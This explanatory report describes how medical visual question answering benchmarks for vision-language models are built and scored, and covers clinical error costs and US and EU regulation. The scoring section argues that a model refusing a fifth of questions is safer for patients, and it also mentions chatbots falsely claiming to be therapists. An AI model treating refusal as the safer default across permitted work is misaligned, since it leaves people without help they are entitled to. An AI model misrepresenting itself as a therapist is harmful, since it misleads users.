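# Evaluating multimodal AI on clinical images: how medical visual question answering is tested and how far it can be relied on

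## Medical visual question answering and how it is scored

Medical visual question answering (VQA) tests artificial intelligence on clinical images. A model receives an image, such as a chest X-ray, and a question about it, and an evaluator compares its answer with a reference answer. A set of such questions with a fixed scoring rule is a benchmark. The questions can ask what kind of scan the image is, which organ it shows, whether a bone is broken or how far a disease has advanced. The scores are hard to interpret because one percentage may cover all these different kinds of question, and because it depends a good deal on how the evaluator reads the model's replies.

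Most of the images come from five specialties. Radiology supplies radiographs (ordinary X-rays) and scans such as CT, MRI and ultrasound, which show the body in cross-section. Pathology supplies microscope images of thin slices of tissue, stained to make cells and their nuclei stand out. Dermatology supplies photographs of the skin and dermoscopy images, which are taken through a lit magnifier held against the skin. Ophthalmology supplies photographs of the retina, at the back of the eye, and optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which use light to show the retina's layers in cross-section. Surgery supplies video of operations, often from a camera inside the body.

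### History: from VQA-RAD to the large collections

The early datasets are still in use, but the first results on them come from models that are long out of date. In 2018 the organisers of the first community-wide medical VQA challenge generated their questions automatically from the captions of journal figures. Lau, Gayen and colleagues (2018), in *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*, objected that many of those questions made no sense to a human reader, and built VQA-RAD by hand. Fifteen clinical trainees looked at radiology images and wrote questions they would ask a colleague, producing 3,515 questions on 315 images. The best model at the time correctly answered 60.6% of the closed test questions and 25.4% of the open ones. Another model, trained on everyday photographs, answered many open questions with "face", "clock" or "banana".

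To produce a large number of questions for *PathVQA*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used a program to rewrite image captions as questions. They proofread the resulting 32,799 questions, which cover 4,998 pathology images from two textbooks and an online library. *SLAKE* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2021) contains 642 radiology images and 14,028 questions in English and Chinese. Doctors chose or rewrote the questions from templates, and some require knowledge from outside the image, such as what an organ does.

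The collections then grew. *OmniMedVQA* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) converted 73 existing sets of labelled images into 127,995 multiple-choice questions on 118,010 images, using a language model to write the wrong options. *GMAI-MMBench* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2024) is another broad benchmark. Some more recent work has aimed at harder questions. *Med-CMR* (Gong, Ji and colleagues, 2025), for example, has 20,653 items from case reports and research articles. Other recent work has returned to questions written by hand. Two pathologists wrote every question in *PathOPEN* (Naeem, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which covers only 157 cases.

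### How a vision-language model answers

The models under test are vision-language models: AI models that take images and text as input and answer in text. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MME-Survey*, describe the usual design. An image encoder turns the picture into numerical features. A connector converts those features into the form in which the language model represents words. The language model takes the converted image and the question as one sequence and writes its answer in tokens (words or pieces of words), each of which depends on everything before it:

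P(answer | image, question) = P(w₁ | image, question) × P(w₂ | w₁, image, question) × …

This formula doesn't require a model to rely much on the image. A question like "Is the heart enlarged?" has a likely answer even without a picture, so careful evaluators also test models on the questions with the images removed, which is called the text-only baseline.

Developers train such a model on pairs of images and captions, then on instructions paired with good responses, and often finally on comparisons in which people or AI models chose the better response. They train a general model mostly on everyday pictures and text. A medically adapted model is a general model trained further on medical images and text. LLaVA-Med, for example, is adapted from the general model LLaVA.

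The evidence that extra medical training helps is weak. When Hu and colleagues tested eight general and four medical models, the general BLIP-2 came first with 50.69%, and the best medical model reached 41.50%. The medical models did relatively well on CT and MRI, which look least like everyday photographs. Gong and colleagues later compared 18 newer models and found no significant advantage for medical models over general ones of the same size. In one pairing, the medical MedGemma-4B scored 14.90% on five-option questions, while the general Gemma3-4B scored 25.98%. Blind guessing would give 20%, so MedGemma's result may reflect trouble with the answer format as much as a lack of medical knowledge.

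### Scoring closed questions

A closed question comes with listed answer options, of which "yes" and "no" are the shortest list. An open question asks for free text. He and colleagues show how both can arise from one image. A caption reports coagulative necrosis, a form of tissue death, in a piece of bowel. The closed version is "Does microscopy show coagulative necrosis of the affected bowel wall and thrombosed vessels?", and its answer is "yes". The open version is "What of the affected bowel wall and thrombosed vessels does microscopy show?", and its answer is "coagulative necrosis". (The program made questions with the answer "no" by swapping in a phrase from some other caption.)

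The open version is written in poor English, and experts have noticed such faults. Pathologists working with Naeem and colleagues marked 17 of 50 yes/no items from PathVQA as impossible to evaluate, but none of the 230 items from PathOPEN. Each pathologist saw different items, and the share of PathVQA items they marked this way ranged from 0 to 70%, so the overall share is uncertain.

Evaluators score closed questions by option matching. The prompt in the supplement to *Med-CMR* lists options A to E and asks for only the letter, and a short program then searches the reply for it. This takes little effort, and anyone who repeats it on the same replies gets the same score. It can fail when a reply contains no readable choice. OpenAI's GPT-5 once described a child's facial features at length and then returned "/S" instead of a letter. Patho-R1, a pathology model that writes out its reasoning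 first, gave Naeem and colleagues a readable choice on only 12 of 20 questions when they cut it off after 16 tokens, and on 17 of 20 when they allowed 256. They count unreadable replies as wrong, so the effect of the short limit would have looked like ignorance of pathology.

The way a model's answer is determined can affect its score more than the choice of model. Hu and colleagues scored each model in two ways. The first method takes the option most similar to the model's written reply as its answer. The second ignores the reply and takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. On questions about lesion severity, the general model mPLUG-Owl scored 38.50% with the first method and 76.96% with the second.

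### Scoring open questions

Somebody has to decide whether the answer to an open question means the same as the reference answer. Lau and colleagues did this by hand. If the question was "where is the lesion?", they gave full credit for either "right lung" or "right upper lobe". If it was "which lobe is the lesion in?", they gave "right lung" half a point.

Hand scoring is slow, so researchers have tried counting the words an answer shares with a reference answer. A common measure, token F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. If the reference is "right upper lobe", the answer "left upper lobe" shares two of three words in each direction and scores 0.67, although it names the wrong lung. "Upper part of the right lung" is close to correct but scores 0.44. BLEU, an overlap measure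 from machine translation, was also misleading on VQA-RAD's closed questions, where answering "no" every time scored 0.832 and the most accurate model scored 0.168.

The usual solution now is to give a second model the question, the reference and the answer, and have it judge whether the answer matches the reference in meaning. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a benchmark of CT and MRI questions, includes an example in its judge's instructions where the reference is "right", the model has answered "right frontal lobe", and the correct verdict is to accept. That seems reasonable, though a judge that sees only text cannot check the added detail about the frontal lobe.

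*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reports that a small judge model agreed with two larger ones on 94.8% and 92.2% of 500 answers. A human expert also backed the small judge in 23 of 27 cases where GPT-5 alone had rejected an answer. But the high agreement comes largely from answers that were plainly wrong, since all three judges rejected 410 of the 500. Of the 90 answers that at least one judge accepted, all three accepted only 35 and disagreed about the other 55.

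Agreement also falls as the task becomes less structured. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured work such as extracting facts from records, and 0.64 to 0.79 on summaries and reports. Naeem and colleagues set a harder task, asking two judge models to grade how close a wrong answer came to the right one. The models' average agreement with pathologists was 0.11 and 0.14 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One model classed 43.2% of the wrong answers as near misses, compared with 14.6% for the pathologists. Only one pathologist rated each item, so the study could not measure how well pathologists agreed with each other.

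Some judges award points for style as well. Gong and colleagues have theirs rate consistency, coherence, visual accuracy and agreement with the reference, with weights of 1, 1, 4 and 4. GPT-5's open score works out as

(97.77 + 88.86 + 4 × 40.45 + 4 × 34.65) / 10 = 48.70.

The judge awards nearly 19 of those points for clear and coherent writing, regardless of whether the answer is correct. GPT-5 scored 34.65 on agreement with the reference alone. Its 57.81% on the multiple-choice questions is a different kind of score and is not directly comparable.

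Rankings can also change with the question format. Among the six small models that Naeem and colleagues tested, Patho-R1 ranked first on multiple-choice questions but fifth on open ones, while LLaVA-Med ranked fifth on multiple-choice and second on open. Six models are too few to show how closely rankings on the two formats agree in general, but these differences are reason enough to report the formats separately.

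### Chance level, accuracy, sensitivity and specificity

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. It means little without the chance level, the score expected from picking options at random. With k options the chance level is 1/k, so it is 50% for yes/no questions and 20% for questions with five options. If the number of options varies, the chance level is the average of 1/k over all the questions. For OmniMedVQA, whose questions have two to four options, this is 28.28%.

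The six models of Naeem and colleagues averaged 62.66% on yes/no questions and 42.36% on five-option questions about the same images. The yes/no result looks better, yet it is 12.66 points above chance and the other is 22.36 points above. (A yes/no test also leaves less room above chance, 50 points against 80. As a share of that room the two results are close, at 25% and 28%.)

Accuracy also hides which mistakes a model makes. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that it correctly flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly clears. Take 100 chest X-rays, 10 of which show a collapsed lung:

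| Model | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| Finds 8 of the 10, wrongly flags 18 of the 90 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

When most questions have the same answer, accuracy can rank a useless model first, because a model that always gives that answer scores well. Benchmark makers reduce this problem by balancing the answers. PathVQA, for example, has 8,145 questions with the answer "yes" and 8,189 with "no". If "yes" always means disease and the halves are equal, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. A score of 75% could then mean 95% sensitivity and 55% specificity, or the reverse, and the difference would matter greatly to a screening clinic.

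### Validation and test splits

Benchmark makers usually divide their questions into training, validation and test splits. Developers fit a model on the training split and compare versions of it on the validation split, which usually has published answers. They use the test split for the final score.

This works only if the test images are new to the model. Liu and colleagues therefore split SLAKE by image, into 450 for training, 96 for validation and 96 for testing, and kept all questions about an image together. VQA-RAD's test set is a random sample of questions from a collection with about ten per image, so an image used in training could appear again in the test. *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) gives data leakage as the reason for replacing VQA-RAD's official split with another. Anyone comparing two VQA-RAD scores should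 check that they come from the same split.

### Software that detects a single finding

Evidence about task-specific imaging software does not apply to vision-language models. Such software is built to detect one finding, such as bleeding in the brain on a CT scan or diabetic damage on a retinal photograph. It takes no question and outputs either a fixed label or a number for how likely the finding is.

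Because a detector outputs a number, a hospital can lower the threshold to catch more disease, though this also produces more false alarms. A tester can measure sensitivity and specificity at each setting, on the kind of patient the software is meant for. A vision-language model that writes "no" has only one setting, and a change of wording may shift it. In 2018 Lau and colleagues found that paraphrasing changed their model's behaviour on 48 of 151 pairs of questions. A hospital can therefore learn very little about a general model from a good trial of a brain-bleed detector, even if both are shown the same scan. It can also learn very little about how well a model detects disease from a good score on a benchmark such as OmniMedVQA. Many OmniMedVQA questions come from image sets with disease labels, which are the usual material for building detectors, but choosing the right disease from a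 list of four is easier than finding it in a patient without a list.

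## Stating the intended use and the cost of each error

Before choosing test questions, an evaluator should write down who will use the model, which images they will ask about, who will check the answers, and what happens to the patient if an answer is wrong. The same wrong answer can do serious harm in one setting and almost none in another, so nobody can judge a score until these points are settled.

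### Four uses of one model

| Use | Who asks, and about what | Who checks | After a missed disease | After a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's photograph | A patient, about a phone picture of a mole | Nobody | The patient may not see a doctor | The patient worries and may book a needless appointment |
| Draft report | A radiologist, about a whole scan | The radiologist edits and signs it | The finding stays out unless the radiologist spots it | The radiologist deletes it, or signs it by mistake |
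| Triage flag | Hospital software, about each new scan | A radiologist reads every scan | The scan waits its normal turn | Other patients' scans wait longer |
| Second opinion | A clinician, about a case already examined | The clinician decides | The clinician may drop a correct suspicion | The clinician may order a needless biopsy |

A patient using a phone has the least protection, because no one else checks the answer before the patient acts on it. The images also differ from those taken in a clinic, so a good score on dermoscopy images is weak evidence of how well a model will interpret a blurred photograph taken in a bathroom.

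When a model drafts the report, safety depends on how many of its mistakes the radiologist catches. Suppose the drafts omit one fracture in each of ten patients. If the radiologist notices eight, two patients go home with a missed fracture. If the radiologist has come to trust the drafts and notices only four, six patients do. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), discusses this tendency, called automation bias. People follow wrong advice, or fail to act because nothing prompted them to, and do so more when they are in a hurry.

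Harrison.ai published two figures for its own drafting tool in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). In a pilot study, the drafts cut reporting time by 49%, and in internal tests they contained on average 63% of the abnormalities a radiologist working alone had missed. Both figures are encouraging, but neither measures the mistakes radiologists made because of a draft.

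A triage flag is safer as long as it only moves scans up the queue. If a hospital puts unflagged scans at the back of the queue, or stops reading some of them, a missed finding does much more harm and the earlier evaluation no longer applies.

A second opinion is useful only where the model is right and the clinician is wrong. If both are right on the same 80% of cases, the model adds nothing. The evaluator therefore has to record the clinician's answer before and after the clinician sees the model's, and count how many answers change from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

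### Why accuracy cannot settle safety

How far anyone can trust a positive answer depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity examines 10,000 people, of whom 1% have the disease:

- Of the 100 people with the disease, it flags 90 and misses 10.
- Of the 9,900 people without it, it clears 8,910 and wrongly flags 990.

It has flagged 1,080 people, and only 90 of them are ill. That is 8.3%, so about eleven in twelve positive answers are wrong. In general,

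share of positive answers that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)),

where prevalence is the share of people examined who have the disease. At a prevalence of 20%, as a specialist clinic might see, the same model's positive answers are right 69% of the time. At 50%, a common mix in a balanced benchmark, they are right 90% of the time. The model's accuracy is 90% in all three settings. (Its negative answers at 1% prevalence are right 99.9% of the time, but 99% of the people examined are healthy anyway.)

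Accuracy also treats every error as equally bad. The table compares three hypothetical models tested on 1,000 people, 100 of whom have cancer. The last two columns add up the harm from each model's errors, counting a false alarm as 1 and a missed cancer as 20 in one and 50 in the other.

| Model | Missed cancers | False alarms | Accuracy | Harm if a miss counts 20 | Harm if a miss counts 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
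| A | 70 | 10 | 92.0% | 1,410 | 3,510 |
| B | 10 | 70 | 92.0% | 270 | 570 |
| C | 5 | 300 | 69.5% | 400 | 550 |

Models A and B are equally accurate, but A misses seven times as many cancers as B, so B is the better of the two whenever a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm. Model C is far less accurate than either, but it is the best of the three if a miss is more than 46 times as bad as a false alarm. This is because C has 5 fewer misses than B and 230 more false alarms, or 46 extra false alarms for each miss avoided.

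That weight depends on what follows each error, such as a second photograph or an operation, so no test can determine it. Clinicians and patients should agree on it before anyone sees the scores, because otherwise it's easy to pick the weight that favours a preferred model. A single weight is also a simplification, since missing a melanoma is worse than missing a slow-growing skin cancer.

### How US regulation ties a claim to a use

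In the United States, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose and no exemption applies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), most AI devices reached the market through the 510(k) procedure. The maker has to show that the new device is substantially equivalent in intended use, technology and performance to one already on the market.

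A clearance therefore supports a particular claim. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reported the clearance of software derived from a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks. The software is cleared to help detect and locate abnormalities such as lung nodules, and the clearance does not cover any other use of the underlying model.

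A small change in how software is used can change its legal position. US law exempts some software that advises clinicians, but not software that analyses medical images. FDA's nonbinding guidance says, for example, that the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for software that summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis for the radiologist to review. If the same software also analyses the image to produce the findings, the rules apply in full. An ordinary photograph counts as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose, and software that gives medical recommendations to patients is also a device. On this reading, a company that sold a model for any of the four uses above would be selling a device.

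General chatbots currently fall outside FDA's purview, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive, although people use them for health questions. This is probably because the law depends on the maker's intended use, and a general chatbot has no single medical purpose. A patient can therefore get an opinion on a mole from a product that no regulator has assessed for that use.

When a government spokesperson answered MedTech Dive's questions in the second half of 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that were generative, meaning that they write text or create other new content. Several report-drafting tools have "breakthrough" status, which is meant to speed up development and review but does not permit their sale. Aidoc's chest X-ray tool received it in June, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation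 for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Harrison.ai's tool received it in November and remains investigational. By Harrison.ai's own count, only 16% of breakthrough devices have been authorised.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on possible rules for generative AI devices, which Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises. The agency would judge risk by how much the software does and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the first scale runs from giving information, such as a risk score, to acting alone, for example by prescribing a drug. A model that tells a patient that a mole is harmless might rank low for how much it does but high for the consequences of an error.

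Testing would have two stages, benchmarking and then clinical confirmation, which FDA compares to the way physicians are trained and evaluated. A score on visual questions could contribute only to the first. Covington notes that the manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, not just the foundation model inside it. A product adds its own instructions and image processing, and either can change the answers.

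The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not binding. The agency presents it as a basis for discussion, with no change of policy. It drew hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The FDA has not yet said how much evidence each level of risk would require.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union regulates medical AI under its device rules, and the AI Act adds further duties for high-risk systems. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if the device rules require an outside body to assess it. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects this to cover the vast majority of such devices, including diagnostic imaging software. Makers of high-risk devices will have to meet requirements on data quality, risk management, human oversight, accuracy and monitoring after sale.

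Those duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them. Stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, have until 2 December 2027. AI in products that already have their own safety rules, including medical devices and therefore most clinical imaging software, has until 2 August 2028. The device rules apply in the meantime. The duties were postponed partly because the technical standards were not ready. The first of these had only just appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

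### The developer's terms

An evaluator should also read the developer's terms for the product and version under test, and keep a dated copy. The terms can forbid diagnostic use, or allow it only if a professional reviews the answer. They may also differ between a chatbot and the same model sold to software companies. Harrison.ai, for example, has released its latest radiology model for research use, which would not cover a hospital using it in patient care.

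A chatbot's description of itself is no substitute for its terms of use. MedTech Dive reports that William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher, warned an FDA advisory meeting that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. Forbidding diagnosis in the terms doesn't make a model safe for diagnosis. If patients are likely to upload photographs anyway, the evaluator should test that use and give its errors full weight.

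### What to fix in advance

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) is the main reporting guideline for diagnostic AI and sets out the minimum that studies should report. Its early items, as they appear in one study's completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, cover the test's intended use, how it fits into the clinical workflow, and the study's objectives and hypotheses. Under the general STARD guideline of 2015, studies should also distinguish cut-offs chosen beforehand from those chosen after seeing the data.

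A companion guideline, *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, covers studies that develop or evaluate language models for healthcare. It emphasises human oversight and separate results for each task.

These are rules for writing up a study, so authors could fill in every item after the test. An evaluator gets more from them by answering the items beforehand and dating the document, because results can't disprove a hypothesis written after they are known.

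### A specification for a triage flag

Suppose a hospital wants a vision-language model to flag collapsed lungs on chest X-rays from its emergency department. The hospital takes 200 of these X-rays a day, and four (2%) show a collapsed lung. The staff agree that leaving one collapsed lung in the normal queue is as bad as 20 false flags. All the figures here are invented.

The hospital now flags nothing, so all four patients wait, and the daily harm is 4 × 20 = 80. A model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would miss an average of 0.4 collapsed lungs a day and raise 9.8 false flags, for a harm of 0.4 × 20 + 9.8 = 17.8. About a quarter of its flags would be right, but the hospital would be much better off, as long as radiologists don't start ignoring the flags.

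| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | One named version, with fixed settings and a fixed prompt |
| Question | "Does this chest X-ray show a collapsed lung? Answer yes or no." |
| Users | Radiologists covering the emergency department |
| Images | Frontal chest X-rays of adults, taken in this hospital; none from patients who already have a chest drain |
| Action | "Yes" moves the X-ray to the front of the queue; "no" or an unreadable reply leaves it in place |
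| Oversight | A radiologist reads every X-ray, flagged or not |
| Cost of a miss | The patient waits up to four hours for a reading; counts as 20 |
| Cost of a false flag | Other patients wait a few minutes longer; counts as 1 |
| Reference answer | Two radiologists who don't see the model's reply; a third decides if they disagree |
| Sample | 7,000 consecutive stored X-rays, with about 140 collapsed lungs, enough to measure a sensitivity near 90% to within about five points |
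| Pass mark | Specificity of at least 95%, and a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity that lies wholly above 80% |
| Permission | The developer's terms allow this test; use on patients would need a separate legal review |
| Not covered | Other findings, children, other hospitals, draft reports, and any use without a radiologist |

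## Choosing test questions: what GMAI-MMBench and MMBU measure

After writing down the intended use, an evaluator needs questions that match it. Writing new ones is slow, so most people start from an existing benchmark. Chen and colleagues published GMAI-MMBench, one of the broadest, in 2024. D'Cunha, Lozano and colleagues released a larger one, *MMBU*, in June 2026 and have since added results for newer models. Both teams made their questions from image collections that already had labels. An evaluator can score a model on just the questions for one kind of image or task, which is usually more informative than the overall score.

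### Building GMAI-MMBench

GMAI-MMBench draws on 284 datasets covering 38 modalities, or kinds of imaging. According to Chen and colleagues, 268 of the datasets are public and 16 come from hospitals that agreed to share their images. The first version of the paper, from August 2024, gives 285 datasets and 39 modalities, and the project's website still shows those counts. The counts of 284 and 38 come from the version published at the NeurIPS conference, so they are the ones to cite.

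Each dataset pairs images with labels, such as "pulmonary nodule", and some also mark where the labelled thing is. Chen and colleagues preferred labels to captions partly because developers usually train vision-language models on images with accompanying text, so the labelled datasets were less likely to be in the training data. That argument was already weak in 2024, because one of the models they tested, MedDr, had been trained on questions made from labelled medical images, and they made their test questions the same way.

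They converted every image to a two-dimensional colour image, including CT and MRI scans, which are stacks of many slices. Then they cleaned up the labels by spelling out abbreviations ("AMD" became "age-related macular degeneration"), using one name for each thing ("lung nodule" became "pulmonary nodule"), and merging left and right ("left kidney" and "right kidney" both became "kidney").

Biomedical engineering students, some of them coauthors, sorted the labels into 18 tasks and 18 hospital departments. Three people tagged each label, and a vote decided where it belonged. A sorting mistake doesn't change a question's correct answer, but it puts the question in the wrong group, which can skew the score for a single department.

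GPT-4o wrote candidate questions for each combination of modality, task and type of marking. People checked that the wording didn't give away the answer, then replaced the modality with a placeholder to make each question a template. A typical question is "Observe the CT image. Can you identify the organ in the highlight area?"

When a question is about the whole image, the wrong options are other labels from the same dataset, because a label from another dataset could also be correct. For example, a retinal photograph labelled only for severe short-sightedness may also show diabetic damage, which would make "diabetic retinopathy" a second right answer. When a question is about a marked area, the wrong options come from a pool shared between datasets.

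The shared pool can produce very weak options. In their presentation slides, Chen and colleagues show a dermoscopy image with a marked area and five possible answers: pleural effusion, esophageal cancer, globules skin lesion, lung consolidation and melanocytic lesions. Three of these are diseases inside the chest. A model that has learned to associate dermoscopy with skin can rule them out without using the image, which raises its chance of guessing correctly from 20% to 50%. The other two options overlap, since globules are a common feature of melanocytic lesions (growths of pigment cells). One example can't show how common such questions are, but an evaluator can find out by reading a hundred of the test questions.

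In the last step, the team dropped poor or unclear images and kept 30 cases per answer, or all of them if there were fewer. They chose images that differed in appearance, source, and the patient's age and sex. This left 25,831 questions, with 4,550 in the validation split and 21,281 in the test split. The team withholds the answers to the test questions.

The limit of 30 cases per disease keeps common diseases from crowding out rare ones. It also removes information about how common each disease is, so readers cannot tell from the scores how often a positive answer would be right in a clinic. Thirty cases are also too few to judge a model on one disease. If it gets 15 of them right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 32% to 68%.

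### The four levels of marking

About half of the questions concern the whole image. The others mark part of it with a box, a mask (a shaded area) or a contour (an outline). Marked questions test something different, because someone has already found the relevant area. A model that can name a nodule inside an outline may still overlook the same nodule on an unmarked X-ray. Overlooking a finding is the main concern when a model flags cases for triage or drafts reports.

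Chen and colleagues found that models did best with contours, slightly worse with masks, and worst with boxes, where they scored lower than on unmarked images. They concluded that models are sensitive to the type of marking. The topics of the box questions could also explain the low scores. By the counts in the early version, 635 of the 1,715 box questions ask what a surgeon is doing in a video frame, and nearly all models were close to chance on those. To isolate the effect of the box, an evaluator would have to show the same structure with each kind of marking.

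### Scoring and the 2024 results

Most questions have one right answer, and the score is the share of questions the model answers correctly. Some questions have several right answers and get two scores. Accuracy, as the paper uses the term, is the share of the model's choices that are right, and recall is the share of the right answers that the model chose. For example, if A and B are right and a model picks A, C and D, its accuracy is 1/3 and its recall is 1/2.

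Recall alone is easy to inflate, because a model that picks every option gets 100%. CogVLM-Chat, a general model, had recall above 90% but only moderate accuracy, which suggests it was choosing too many options. No model reliably picked exactly the right set. These questions are also a poor guide to clinical work, since about half of them (2,927 of 5,645 in the early version's list) come from a collection of microscope images showing where proteins sit inside cells.

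On questions with one right answer, GPT-4o had the highest overall score of the 50 models, with 53.96% on the test split. Gemini 1.5 came second with 48.36%, and the best medical model, MedDr, scored 43.69%. The chance level was 25.94%. These results are now of historical interest, but developers still use the benchmark. *MedXIAOHE* (2026), which describes a recent medical model, lists it among the public tests of medical imaging.

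Comparisons between old and new scores need to account for how often each model refused to answer. When a reply contained no clear choice, Chen and colleagues used another model to extract one, and counted the reply as an error if that failed. They report that GPT-4o, GPT-4V and the Gemini models commonly refused because of their safety rules. Claude 3 Opus scored 1.61% on one task where blind guessing would give 38.20%. Wrong choices alone are unlikely to produce a score that low, so most of its replies were probably refusals or unreadable.

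Counting refusals as errors hides a difference that matters to patients. Take two models, each asked 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 48 | 52 | 0 | 48% |
| Refuses a fifth of the questions | 48 | 32 | 20 | 48% |

For a patient with a photograph of a mole, the second model is much safer than the first. Evaluators should therefore report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

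### What the design leaves untested

The labels merge left and right, so a model could score 100% and still put every tumour on the wrong side. Chen and colleagues merged them deliberately, to test understanding and reasoning rather than the ability to tell left from right. The omission is serious when the model being tested drafts reports, and the evaluator has to add questions about sides.

The questions also give the modality, a hint of the task and the marking, but no patient history such as age, symptoms or earlier scans. A pale patch in the lung may be an infection or a tumour, and a radiologist would want to know whether the patient has a fever and whether the patch was there last year. The score may therefore be too low for a model that would use such facts well, or too high for one that would answer wrongly when given a misleading history.

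GMAI-MMBench also cannot measure how well a model reads a whole scan, because its flattened scans don't include neighbouring slices. On one CT slice, a blood vessel seen end-on can look like a nodule, and a radiologist tells them apart by scrolling to the next slice.

Clinicians did not take the test either. Chen and colleagues call GPT-4o's score too low for clinical use, which is very likely true, but they have no clinician's score to compare it with. They planned to add human results later. Even a specialist may be unable to answer some questions from a single picture, in which case the highest possible score is below 100% by an unknown amount.

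### Wrong answers in the key

An answer key made from existing labels repeats any mistakes in them. Chen and colleagues describe their source images as annotated by professional doctors and say that they removed questions with incorrect answers. But 2,293 of the questions with several right answers use chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. Software extracted the labels for these X-rays from written reports, without a doctor looking at the images again. Such a label can be wrong because the software misread the report or because the radiologist saw no need to mention a finding. Somebody qualified has to re-examine the images to find these errors, since comparing the answer key with the original labels won't reveal them.

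Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. If 10% of the key is wrong, a perfect model scores 90%. A model that is truly right 95% of the time differs from the key on 14% to 15% of questions, and in about two-thirds of those cases the model is right and the key is wrong. For a model that is right half of the time, that share is only about a tenth. Key errors therefore do little to explain why GPT-4o scored 54% in 2024, but they could easily determine which of two strong models ranks higher today.

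An evaluator can estimate the error rate with a small audit. Two specialists answer a random sample of the chosen questions without seeing the answer key, and a third settles their disagreements. The specialists should also be able to mark a question as having no clear answer or more than one. If they reject 10 of 200 answers in the key, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 9%. Two models whose scores differ by less than the error rate may be equally accurate. The sample should be random because checking only the questions a favoured model got wrong would correct the key errors that lowered its score but leave those that raised it.

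### How MMBU differs

MMBU has about 78,000 questions from 410 datasets. D'Cunha and colleagues started with 122 datasets that experts had named, and an AI agent added about 1,200 candidates from public repositories. Experts cut the pool to 440 and then to 410. The team left out datasets that developers often use to train medical models and datasets whose labels came from language models.

Three experts rechecked the questions and image descriptions. Of the eight people who worked on the labels and descriptions, one had ten years' experience in clinical pathology and another had twelve in surgery. The other six came from biomedical engineering and informatics, with one to five years' experience. That experience is enough to spot a missing label or a badly worded question, but probably not a subtle misdiagnosis, so the answer key is worth auditing here too.

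The benchmark has four tasks:

- **Whole-image classification:** naming what the image shows.
- **Classification of a boxed area:** naming what is inside a given box.
- **Classification of an outlined area:** the same, with a mask in place of the box.
- **Detection:** finding a named thing and giving the box that contains it.

Each task has a closed and an open version. In closed detection the model chooses from several boxes, and in open detection it must supply the coordinates. A box counts as correct if its intersection over union with the reference box is at least 0.5. Intersection over union is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the reference is a square 100 pixels wide and the model's box is the same size but shifted 30 pixels to the right, they share 7,000 pixels and cover 13,000, which gives 0.54 and passes. With a shift of 40 pixels, the result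 is 6,000/14,000, or 0.43, and the box fails.

The questions come with three levels of context: none, the modality only, or a full description. The full description can include the stain, the part of the body and how the sample was prepared, but no disease names or hints of cancer. It covers only the image, not the patient's symptoms, so it doesn't fill the gap that GMAI-MMBench leaves.

MMBU shares several authors with GMAI-MMBench and reuses some of its images, so good results on both are weaker evidence than good results on two independent tests. MMBU also includes many laboratory images, such as those from electron microscopy, which a hospital should filter out when choosing a model for its clinics.

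### Results for current models

The most recent comparison gives models the full description. The first score column is the mean accuracy over all eight task versions. The closed and open means are simple averages of the four task scores of each kind. The last two columns come from a separate set of difficult open questions, part public and part private.

| Model | Full-context mean | Closed mean | Open mean | Public hard set | Private hard set |
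|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.453 | 0.554 | 0.352 | 0.370 | 0.336 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.425 | 0.511 | 0.340 | 0.348 | 0.304 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.404 | 0.515 | 0.294 | 0.318 | 0.274 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.396 | 0.511 | 0.282 | 0.288 | 0.248 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.365 | 0.484 | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.238 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.361 | 0.465 | 0.257 | 0.279 | 0.270 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.343 | 0.443 | 0.243 | 0.254 | 0.218 |
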